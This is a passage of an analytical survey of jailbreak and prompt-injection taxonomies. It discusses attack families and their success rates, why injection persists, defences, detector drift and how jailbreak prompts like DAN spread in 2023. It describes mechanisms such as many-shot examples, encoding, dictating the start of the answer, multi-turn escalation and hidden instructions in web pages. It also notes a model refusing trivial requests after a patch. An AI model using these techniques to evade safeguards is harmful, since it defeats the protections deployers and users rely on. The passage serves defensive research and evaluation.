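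The data poisoning family has a misleading name, since the user contaminates only the conversation, not the training data. The user might introduce false premises, raise the stakes a little with each message, or supply many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These attacks exploit models' normally useful ability to learn patterns from examples in their input without any change to their weights, and their tendency to stay consistent with earlier messages. A safeguard that checks one message at a time misses the drift, so the defence is to screen the whole conversation and include long conversations in safety training.

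The exercise in Rome produced these success rates:

| Label | Conversations | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
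| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the families. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations, which means many successes appear in several rows. The students also chose which techniques to use on which tasks, so a family's rate may partly reflect how easy its tasks were; one task had a success rate of 48%. The gap between encoding and no technique is small enough to be chance, and encoding may also have done badly because a model as small as Minerva couldn't read the disguised text. A family's average can also hide large differences between techniques. Dictating the start of the answer succeeded in 31% of the conversations that used it, although the rate for its family was 12%.

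### What the seven families handle poorly

The scheme lists gradual steering as one technique within data poisoning, but a user can spread almost any technique over several messages. Someone might set up a story in one message, claim authority in another and make the request in a third. The labels would record fiction and privilege escalation but not the order, which may be what made the attack work. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) uses both of the original failures to explain why such conversations are a problem. Following instructions across several messages is part of being helpful, so it can compete with safety, and such conversations were uncommon in safety training. On this account, safety training needs to include harmful requests that emerge over several messages.

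Giarrusso and colleagues keep automated search outside the seven families because it is a way to find weaknesses rather than a weakness itself. They labelled 51 conversations "automatic attacks", of which 12 (23.5%) succeeded, a higher rate than for any family. But the students had no time to run a search themselves, so they used strings that other researchers had already found by optimisation. The figure therefore measures how well those strings transfer to a new model.

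Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, distinguish the main ways to search for attack prompts. Some methods use numerical signals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each token or, with white-box access, the calculated effect of each small change to the prompt. Others have a second language model write and revise prompts, or vary a stock of existing ones. Optimising individual tokens often produces strange text that a filter can detect, while prompts written by a language model read like ordinary text. Limiting how many messages an account can send helps against searches that query the developer's service, but not against searches run on the attacker's own copy of an open model.

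The name of an automated attack does not fully describe it, because its success can also depend on the helper model it uses. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model in one attack, the success rate against Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, ranged from 27% to 61%. Some helper models refused to take part, so one model's safeguards can hinder an attack on another.

Long prompts fall into two of the seven families. Prompts containing examples of an assistant complying count as data poisoning, while requests buried in very long text count as cognitive overload. The distinction is defensible because the model learns from the content of the examples in the first case and supposedly loses track of the request in the second. In practice the two are difficult to tell apart, because a prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long. One could separate them by replacing the examples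 with harmless text of the same length. If the attack still worked, the content of the examples couldn't be the reason. Capping input length would limit both kinds of attack, but it would also turn away people with long documents.

Images get a brief mention under encoding and obfuscation, as places to hide instructions, and audio gets no category. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that handle more than text, applies the two original failures to these attacks as well. That explanation fits a picture containing written words, because a model may have learned to read the words without learning to refuse harmful requests presented that way. It fits less well when an attacker has optimised small changes to an image's pixels. That attack resembles older ones on image classifiers and exploits the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in the input. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*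 (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also describes audio attacks that simulate emotion, which seem to be a form of persuasion. Text filters miss all of these attacks unless something first converts the image or sound to text, and that conversion would lose the pixel changes and probably the tone of voice.

The scheme also barely covers agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and take actions with tools such as search engines, databases or shopping sites. Mao and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks for 20 apples, but an attacker interferes and the agent puts 10 bananas in the shopping cart. They call this a jailbreak, but it is closer to indirect prompt injection, because the user has lost control of the agent and nobody has obtained forbidden help.

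### Why prompt injection has a different root

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate solutions. If refusal training were perfect and the model never gave harmful help, jailbreaks would stop working. The hotel's hidden instruction to praise the breakfast would still work, because praising a breakfast is harmless and the model would have no reason to refuse. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from the material it works on would ignore the hotel's instruction, but users could still jailbreak it because they are entitled to give it instructions.

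The cause of injection is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the prompt that describes the task, $d$ the outside data and $M$ the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the usual arrangement as

$$M(p \,\|\, d),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The model receives one long text. If $d$ contains an instruction, nothing in the arrangement prevents the model from following it. Developers often put labels or special markers around $d$, but the model processes these together with everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

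This problem has come up before in computer security, as the comparison with SQL injection suggests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a comparison with the buffer overflow, in which data spills into the part of a computer's memory that controls what the program does next. Engineers found good fixes for both. Processors can refuse to run anything stored in memory reserved for data. Databases can use parameterised queries, which means they read the command with gaps in it before filling the gaps with the visitor's text, so they don't treat anything in that text as a command.

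The database fix depends on SQL's strict grammar, which defines exactly where a command begins and ends. English has no such rules, so a sentence in an email may be an instruction to the assistant, an instruction to the reader or a quotation from somebody else, and the assistant often needs to understand it to do its job. The problem may be worse in larger models. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they follow instructions more capably, which makes it easier for attackers to plant instructions in data.

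*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. Current models turn instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space, and the proof concerns models in which nothing enforces a separation between them. The result doesn't apply to a system with an enforced boundary, and it doesn't establish how often an attack would succeed without one. Even if perfect prevention is impossible, a defence that stopped all but one injection in a million would still be very useful.

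Researchers disagree about where to enforce the boundary between instructions and data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that it has to be outside the model, and cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably got models to keep the two apart. The *Lifecycle* survey is more open to solutions inside the model, such as training it to respect labels that mark some text as untrusted, but acknowledges that it is difficult to make the labels effective. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists defences of both kinds. Instruction hierarchies train a model to rank the operator above the user and the user above a web page. Information-flow controls track where data came from and restrict what it can influence.

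Privilege separation also puts the boundary outside the model. One model reads the untrusted page but has no access to tools, and it can pass on only certain kinds of data, such as numbers or dates. A second component, which never sees the page, takes the actions. If the traveller's assistant worked this way, the hotel's instruction couldn't get through a channel that carries only room prices. The hotel could still get the first model to report a false price, so the design limits the damage without making the data trustworthy. It also rules out some things people want from an assistant, such as summaries of web pages.

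Injection and jailbreaking overlap in the seven families. Privilege escalation and demands to ignore earlier instructions both exploit the missing boundary between the operator's text and the user's. Giarrusso and colleagues equate their goal-conflict family with "goal hijacking", a term that researchers first used for prompt injection. Some of the tasks in Rome, such as extracting the secret word, were direct injections by the definitions used here. The difference between the root causes of injection and jailbreaking is therefore clearest for indirect injection, in which the person who writes the instruction has no right to give any.

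### The families in two larger schemes

Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 papers and last updated their collection in May 2026. They label what an attacker does separately from the weakness that makes the attack work, and an attack can have several labels of each kind. Xu and colleagues assign each attack to one of seven types according to its dominant mechanism. The table matches the categories by their definitions, so a particular attack may fall into categories that the table doesn't match. The last three rows cover attacks that fit poorly into the seven families.

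| Family | Hong and colleagues: procedure | Hong and colleagues: weakness | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Intent concealment; behaviour vulnerabilities | Role-play; hypothetical scenarios | Strategy |
| Privilege escalation | Behaviour vulnerabilities | Overreliance on user instructions | Strategy |
| Persuasion | Intent concealment | Psychological manipulation | Strategy |
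| Cognitive overload | Decomposition; intent concealment | Contextual ambiguity; context length | Strategy |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation and encoding; substitution | Format exploitation | Flaw; shuffle |
| Goal conflict | Behaviour vulnerabilities; learning mechanisms | Overreliance on user instructions | Strategy |
| Data poisoning (of the conversation) | Multi-turn techniques; behaviour vulnerabilities | In-context learning; contextual ambiguity | Multi-round; no clear place for long lists of examples |
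| Automated search | Black-box and white-box optimisation; LLM-assisted techniques | Whatever the search finds, often conditional compliance (unsafe only under particular conditions) | Logprob (numerical signals); LLM; template |
| Images and audio | Defence bypass, through uncovered media | No separate category | None |
| Indirect injection into agents | Defence bypass, through poisoned sources and tools | Overreliance on user instructions; function calls | None |

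## Do the taxonomies agree, and do they help defenders?

Two taxonomies can use similar category names and still classify the same attack differently. For example, an attacker may fill a prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Giarrusso and colleagues call this data poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *PIAtlas*, a taxonomy of prompt injections, classify it as structural spoofing because the examples imitate the conversational format that a model has learned to rely on. A request that escalates over several messages is also data poisoning in the first scheme, but it is social engineering in the second because it exploits earlier commitments. Both classifications are reasonable, but a success rate for data poisoning in the first scheme has no counterpart in the second.

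The lack of shared categories makes it hard for defenders to combine results. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets, which together contained 1,488 categories. They also surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standardised set of attack categories.

### Are the categories exclusive and complete?

The categories usually overlap, as their authors admit. For example, Giarrusso and colleagues classify hiding harmful text inside an innocent summarising task as goal conflict, but note that it overlaps with cognitive overload. Hong and colleagues say that their units of attack are not mutually exclusive.

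Completeness is harder to judge. Damianakis and Psounis hold the request fixed and list six other things an attacker could change in the injected text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to inspection, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. Each defines one class, and none of the 1,488 earlier categories required a seventh.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any injected text that fits no other class goes into the instruction class by default, so very little could be left over. Damianakis and Psounis also exclude the attacker's goal, the route by which the text arrives, the method of finding it, and images or audio altered without any readable instruction. They call their coverage a hypothesis and say what would justify adding a seventh class. It would have to work through something the six don't cover, be impossible to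 describe as a technique within them, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and need its own kind of defence. These conditions keep the scheme tidy, but they also mean a new class would be added only after attackers had used it several times.

### Would two people file the same attack alike?

Raw agreement between labellers can mislead, because two people who put nearly everything in the same category will agree often without judging anything well. Researchers therefore often report a kappa statistic,

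$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of cases and would have agreed on 80% by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1.

People agree well about whether an attack worked. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for three annotators on 100 answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a kappa of 0.80 on 120 answers that received a second label. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.823 on 400 answers, each labelled by three people.

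There is much less evidence about whether people agree on the kind of attack. Giarrusso and colleagues don't report in their conference paper how often two labellers agreed on the hand-labelled conversations from Rome. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack templates, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. They compared the two sets using micro-F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that the human also gave with the share of the human's that the model also gave. The score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques within them.

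These good scores show that a model can follow the written rules. However, the human helped write the rules, so we don't know whether two outsiders would agree as often. Micro-F1 also doesn't correct for chance, which matters when one class is very common.

In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models labelled prompts by the class of cyber-attack requested, and their overall agreement was low (kappa 0.053). Kappa was at least 0.60 for narrow classes such as keylogging and password cracking, but 0.37 for malware, a broader class. The paper attributes the low overall figure partly to the number of classes and to how it set up the calculation, so 0.053 probably exaggerates the disagreement. The gap between narrow and broad classes is more informative. It suggests that labellers agree more easily on a class like keylogging than on one that covers many different things, as most jailbreak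 families do.

An experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked GPT-5 to name the techniques that had worked in 91 successful attacks. On average, it found 22% of the families that the human labellers had assigned. With the taxonomy in its prompt, it found 26% of the families and 20% of the more specific techniques one level down. Long conversations are harder to label than short templates, and GPT-5 had to guess which techniques were likely to make the next answer comply. Even so, it missed about three-quarters of the human labels, so it was not classifying the attacks the way the human labellers did.

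### Where the "dominant mechanism" rule fails

Hybrid attacks are a problem for any scheme that allows only one label per attack. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks with four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the most specific level. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to one leaf according to its dominant mechanism. The advantages are that each attack counts once, the percentages add up to 100, and two laboratories can check whether they tested the same kinds of attack.

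The rule breaks down when the parts of an attack work only together. Suppose a harmful request succeeds 5% of the time when sent unchanged, 5% when set in a story, 5% when encoded, and 60% when both encoded and set in a story. Neither mechanism is dominant, because either alone achieves nothing. If $s_0$ is the success rate of the plain request, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the rates with one part added, and $s_{ab}$ the rate with both, the effect of combining them is

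$$s_{ab} - s_a - s_b + s_0,$$

which here is 55 percentage points. A single label can't record that number, and nobody can calculate it without testing the parts separately.

The dominant mechanism can also depend on the model. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that combines an encoded request with demands about the answer's opening and style. They classify attacks by how the prompts are produced and list this one under obfuscation.

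| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 38% | 52% |
| Encoded | 49% | 15% |
| Encoded, with demands about the answer | 74% | 13% |

On GPT-4, encoding the request raised the success rate by 11 points, and the demands then raised it by another 25. The label "obfuscation" therefore describes the encoding, which seems to have contributed less than the demands, although confirming this would require a result for the demands alone. On Vicuna, a much weaker model, encoding lowered the success rate and the demands didn't help. A defender who relied on the label might decode incoming messages but do nothing about the demands.

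Damianakis and Psounis avoid the problem by labelling pieces of text instead of whole attacks. They find each shortest stretch of text that changes one of their six features and give it the matching class, so an attack gets one class per piece. This keeps the information that a single label discards, but it doesn't show which pieces made the attack work.

### Why a tree can't list the combinations

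FAR.AI's leaderboard paper works from a list of 67 techniques. Choosing two of them gives

$$\binom{67}{2} = 2{,}211$$

pairs, and choosing three gives 47,905 triples. If order matters, as it may in a conversation, there are 287,430 triples. A tree with a separate leaf for each would be useless to a human reader, and it would still leave out attacks that use four techniques. Testing is also expensive. The MLCommons benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, so trying every unordered triple once on each would take about 12.6 million answers per model, before anyone repeated a test or changed the wording.

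Many of those combinations would be pointless, so defenders have fewer attacks to worry about. Damianakis and Psounis found that the median template in thirteen benchmarks used three techniques from two classes. About 77% of the templates used only one or two classes, and none used more than five. Six classes can be combined in only 21 ways if each attack uses one or two of them, and a defender could reasonably test all 21.

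But those templates came from benchmarks, and people who write benchmarks may favour simple attacks. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which contestants attacked an email assistant protected by live defences. The contestants favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks undersample, so a defender who tested the common combinations in the benchmarks would have prepared for somewhat different attacks from those the contestants used.

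Combining techniques doesn't always help the attacker. In the exercise in Rome, the most effective pair of techniques was dictating the start of the answer and mixing legitimate goals with harmful ones. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, about the same rate as dictating the start in general, so there is little sign that the second technique added anything. Both techniques belong to the goal-conflict family, so a record of families alone would not show that the attack combined them.

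### Does a taxonomy help a detector?

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 recognised jailbreak attempts better when its prompt included their taxonomy. They used the same 91 successful attacks, having excluded those aimed at the system prompt or its restrictions because whether those were malicious was a matter of opinion. GPT-5 read only the user's messages.

| | Detected with taxonomy | Missed with taxonomy |
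|---|---|---|
| Detected without taxonomy | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without taxonomy | 13 | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9% to 78.0%, and the improvement on these conversations is probably real. If the taxonomy made no difference, the 15 changed verdicts should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 13 to 2 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

It is less clear that the taxonomy made GPT-5 a better detector. All 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A long list of jailbreak techniques might make a model flag more conversations, including harmless ones, and the experiment had no harmless conversations to test this. It also didn't compare the taxonomy with other advice of similar length. Since the researchers had refined the taxonomy using conversations from the same exercise, the test favoured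 it. A fair trial would use attacks collected later by other people, mixed with innocent requests for crime fiction and explanations of computer viruses.

### What the comparison of 17 attacks found

Chu and colleagues offer better evidence that classification can be useful. They ran 17 attacks against nine models, using ten questions for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences. In their scheme, heuristic attacks automatically change existing prompts, usually ones written by people, while feedback attacks use scores or gradients to guide each successive change.

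| How the prompts are produced | Attacks | Average success, no added defence | Average success, all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the internet | 3 | 43–62% | 0% |
| Obfuscation | 4 | 16–63% | 2–36% |
| Heuristic search | 3 | 58–87% | 0% |
| Feedback-guided search | 4 | 45–65% | 2–19% |
| Written by a fine-tuned model | 2 | 34–56% | 0–4% |

The most successful attack in the study was a heuristic one, but Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut the success rates of all three heuristic attacks to 1% or less on its own. Chu and colleagues think this is because these attacks start from a fixed stock of human-written prompts, so the prompts they produce resemble one another and don't look like ordinary messages. On this evidence, a team with limited time should worry more about some attacks with middling success rates than about the one that succeeds most often against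 an undefended model.

The six categories are only a rough guide to which attacks will survive. The defence tests left out the sixth, which changes a model's sampling settings. The obfuscation category includes both the attack that did best against the combined defences, at 36%, and one that fell to 2%. Whether an attack starts from existing prompts is a better guide. All four attacks that stayed above 15% needed no starting prompt, although two others that needed none fell below 5%. Categories based on that feature might have been more useful to defenders, but nobody could have known this before the experiment.

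The attack success rates need careful reading because the questions succeeded 42% of the time on average with no attack. The models readily answered questions in some milder categories, such as political campaigning. Several attacks had lower success rates than that. The defence tests measured how many attacks got through but not how many innocent messages were blocked, and eight defences that each block some innocent messages could make a product very annoying.

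### What happened when MLCommons built a benchmark on a taxonomy

The MLCommons benchmark sends each model a set of harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks. Its main measure is the Resilience Gap,

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's safety standard. On its page about the benchmark, MLCommons reports that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as in ordinary safety testing. This is good evidence that ordinary safety scores overstate how models behave when someone is trying to misuse them. But MLCommons also said of version 0.5, the first release, that the judges' error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

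The October 2026 results from Maple and colleagues are more mixed. Across eight open-weight systems, the rate of unsafe answers rose under attack by an average of 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise for the three smaller systems was about 21 points. If each system counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Attacks therefore don't always make models less safe, at least when they are known attacks sent in a single message.

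A negative gap isn't necessarily good news, because the model may have misunderstood the rewritten request, or the judge may have made more mistakes in one condition than in the other. The model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even a harmless request. Chu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1, which refused attacks more often than plain questions on some topics. Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, because a system can be safe without being able to do anything.

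The taxonomy was useful for checking the judges. When MLCommons implemented attacks from across its categories, it found that a judge's overall accuracy could hide systematic failures, and it now recommends measuring accuracy separately for each family. Suppose a judge misses 5% of successful attacks in nine families and 60% in a tenth. If the families are equally common, it misses 10.5% overall, which may look acceptable, but attacks in the tenth family appear much less successful than they are. Maple and colleagues had to drop one of their twelve attacks, from the content framing and deception category, because their judge couldn't evaluate it properly.

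### The case against taxonomies, and the reply

The main objection to taxonomies is that they describe past attacks. Defenders who train and test against their categories may get good at stopping known attacks while attackers move on to others. Some evidence supports this worry. Hong and colleagues say that existing resources over-represent early role-play prompts sent in a single message. Prompt Guard almost eliminated attacks built on familiar prompts, but two feedback-guided attacks still succeeded against it more than half the time. The MLCommons benchmark tests known classes of attack by design and omits images, agents and attacks spread over several messages.

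But nobody can see such gaps without some list of what there is to cover. MLCommons (2026) argues that an organisation that has to justify its testing to auditors needs more than a collection of prompts. MLCommons's own benchmark has twelve attacks, each assigned to one of the taxonomy's seventeen leaves, so an auditor can see that at least five leaves went untested. An auditor would have learned less from ten thousand unsorted prompts, even though they would have looked more thorough. The evidence that benchmarks neglect the mechanisms contestants favoured in LLMail-Inject also depends on a taxonomy, because Damianakis and Psounis had to label both sets of attacks in the same way to compare them.

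I find the reply convincing as a reason to have a taxonomy, but it doesn't remove the objection. Testing twelve of seventeen leaves covers about 71% of the leaves, but that figure doesn't measure coverage of the attacks people will use next year. It omits unknown families and counts a common family the same as a rare one. MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test but doesn't help with attacks that belong to no leaf.

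Researchers could test a taxonomy by leaving it unchanged for a year, then asking several people who didn't write it to classify the attacks that had appeared since. The share of attacks they couldn't classify would show how well the taxonomy covers new ones, and their disagreements would provide the missing measure of how consistently different people classify the same attack.

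## How do new attack families appear, spread and fade?

Most new jailbreak prompts belong to old families. For example, someone rewords or extends a role-play prompt that has stopped working, and the new version exploits the same weakness. Several new families appeared soon after models gained a new ability. The best evidence on how attacks spread and fade comes from 2023, when hobbyists shared jailbreaks in places where researchers could count them.

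### What came before each family

The dates below are rough and mostly come from published research, so attackers may have used some of these techniques earlier.

| Period | Family | What came first | Evidence that it was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2022 | Shared role-play prompts | ChatGPT's release | Strong |
| 2023 | Encodings and translation | Models that could read text their refusal training missed | Strong for encodings |
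| 2022–2023 | Automated search | Open weights and capable helper models | Some methods need them |
| From 2023 | Web pages, images and tools | Models that could read or use them | The attacks need them |
| 2024 | Escalation over several messages | No clear trigger | Sequence only |
| 2024 | Very long lists of examples | Models that could read longer prompts | The attack needs them |
| 2025–2026 | Attacks written by reasoning models | Models better at planning | Mostly sequence |

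An attack can depend on a new model ability even if something else prompted it. For example, nobody could hide instructions in a picture until models accepted pictures. That explains why the attack didn't appear earlier, but not why somebody tried it when they did.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon sharing prompts that asked it to play a character without rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". The release clearly triggered these attacks, because the prompts named ChatGPT and referred to OpenAI's policies.

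Encoding attacks have the best experimental support. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments, Base64 attacks worked far better against GPT-4 than against a smaller model that could barely read Base64. Translation attacks may have a similar cause. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen et al., 2024, since extended to 2026) attributes them to gaps in safety training for other languages.

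Automated search for attacks began before ChatGPT. The survey dates one early tool, PromptInject, to 2022. Two influential methods, GCG and PAIR, followed in 2023. GCG needs the weights of some model, which open-weight models such as Vicuna, released in March 2023, provided. PAIR has one language model write and revise attacks on another, often with fewer than 20 queries. Both methods were practical because automation took few resources.

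The timing of attacks that escalate over several messages is harder to explain. Peng and colleagues date two well-known examples, Crescendo and Speak Out of Turn, to 2024, but chatbots had been holding conversations since 2022. Perhaps attackers turned to longer conversations because developers had got better at stopping single messages. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that single messages already worked and that sending several takes an attacker more effort, so people had little reason to try long conversations earlier. That motive is plausible, but the dates alone don't establish it.

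The long-context attack has a clearer history, in which a new model ability extended an existing technique. In 2023, researchers described an attack that used a few planted examples of harmful answers, and Anthropic later disclosed a version that used many. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) connects the later version to larger context windows, which let a model read more text at once.

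Researchers had also shown by 2023 that attackers could use outside content to take over applications built on language models. The possible damage grew as developers connected models to more systems. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs* includes jailbreaks that make robots take harmful physical actions.

Peng and colleagues describe a shift in 2025 and 2026 towards attacks that AI systems plan and carry out themselves, and attacks that exploit the target's step-by-step reasoning. The first kind needs a capable helper model. Hong and colleagues showed that the choice of helper matters, but didn't isolate the effect of its reasoning ability.

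There is only weak evidence that patches trigger new attacks, as we would expect in an arms race. Gasmi and colleagues write that new variants often appear within days of a patch, but instead of dated observations they cite an online essay about how chatbots take on personas. The length of shared prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past new safeguards, but the updates also made the model more capable, and in tests of 55 prompts, longer ones didn't succeed significantly more often. Even if patches did lead users to write longer role-play prompts, those prompts wouldn't be a new attack family.

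### How prompts spread in 2023

The prompt lengths come from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources, including Reddit, prompt-sharing websites and Discord chat servers. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

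Shen and colleagues grouped related prompts by measuring how similar the wording of each pair was, linking the pairs above a threshold, and running an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. This gave 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they call "communities". These clusters don't correspond to attack families, because two role-play prompts with different wording would land in different clusters. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts.

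Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first. The DAN cluster, which Shen and colleagues call "Basic", started on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a defender who watched only websites would typically have learned of a new prompt weeks late.

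Users deliberately slowed the spread of some prompts. A cluster called "Anarchy" took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The study probably understates this secrecy, because its six servers came from the 20 with the most members in a search for "ChatGPT", and people intent on hiding a prompt can use a smaller server.

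Sharing then seemed to move to websites. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Some of this apparent move may have been a rise in sexual role-play that users tagged as jailbreaking. Piet and colleagues later reviewed what seems to be a larger release of the same collection, with 2,674 supposed jailbreaks after they removed duplicates. They excluded 1,036 from FlowGPT, the main website, because these were stories meant to produce explicit content and nobody could reuse them for other harmful requests.

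### How long prompts last

Shen and colleagues found that small clusters of jailbreak prompts lasted an average of 42 days from first post to last and involved two accounts. The 11 larger clusters averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. They suggest that people copy and modify prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear.

That is probably right, but the way they measured lifespan exaggerates the difference. A cluster with more posts will tend to have a longer gap between its first and last, even if it isn't any more durable. If $n$ posts fall at random within a period of $T$ days, the expected gap is

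$$T\cdot\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

If 24 posts fall at random within 226 days, the expected gap between the first and last is 208 days. With two posts, it is 75 days. Much of the difference could therefore come from the number of posts alone. The data could also understate the difference, because three of the large clusters had posts in December 2023, when the collection ended, and may have continued for much longer.

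A prompt may also stay online after it stops working. But five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. To find out when prompts stopped working, Shen and colleagues tested them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They asked each of 390 questions on 13 forbidden topics five times with each of five prompts from every large cluster. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller clusters.

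| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters | Smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The first column is high because the topics include some, such as financial advice, on which the model answered readily. That column hardly changed, while success with the jailbreaks collapsed in November. The November version refused to add one and one when the sum came with an old jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise the jailbreaks without making it more cautious about the questions. Small changes to the wording brought the average success rate of the large clusters back up to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

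This is good evidence that a patch can make existing prompts much less effective, but it is less clear that patches make people stop sharing them. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have ended the Basic cluster. However, its last prompt appeared on 11 October, 26 days before the November version came out, and the June version had made almost no difference to the average for the large clusters. OpenAI could have changed the ChatGPT website before it changed the developer versions in the table. Users may also just have preferred newer prompts.

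Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) do find a change in June 2023. They assembled more than 2.2 million real conversations for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. In WildChat, the one large dataset with usable dates, the chatbot's replies became less toxic that month and mostly stayed that way, while users' messages remained about as toxic and as complex as before. They attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

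The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic scorer rates both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This definition includes a user and a chatbot swearing at each other, but excludes a polite request for malware that gets a polite answer. An update could easily have made the model less rude without making it better at resisting DAN.

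Creo and colleagues also conclude that there is no escalating arms race, because jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations and didn't grow more complex over time. Their measures of complexity include vocabulary, readability and how much a text can be compressed. These measures would not detect a new family that used simple language, such as a conversation in which every message looks ordinary.

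### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues studied how changes in jailbreaks affect a detector's performance. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week. Having a person label each week's messages would be expensive, so they had the detector label them and trained the next version on those labels. With the threshold set so that one harmless message in a thousand raised an alarm, weekly retraining cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as good as retraining on human labels.

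Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If this week's prompts closely resemble last week's, the detector labels most of them correctly, and the next version learns the small differences. But the first version needs enough examples to learn from. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the detector wrongly flags three in every thousand harmless messages.

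| Human-labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

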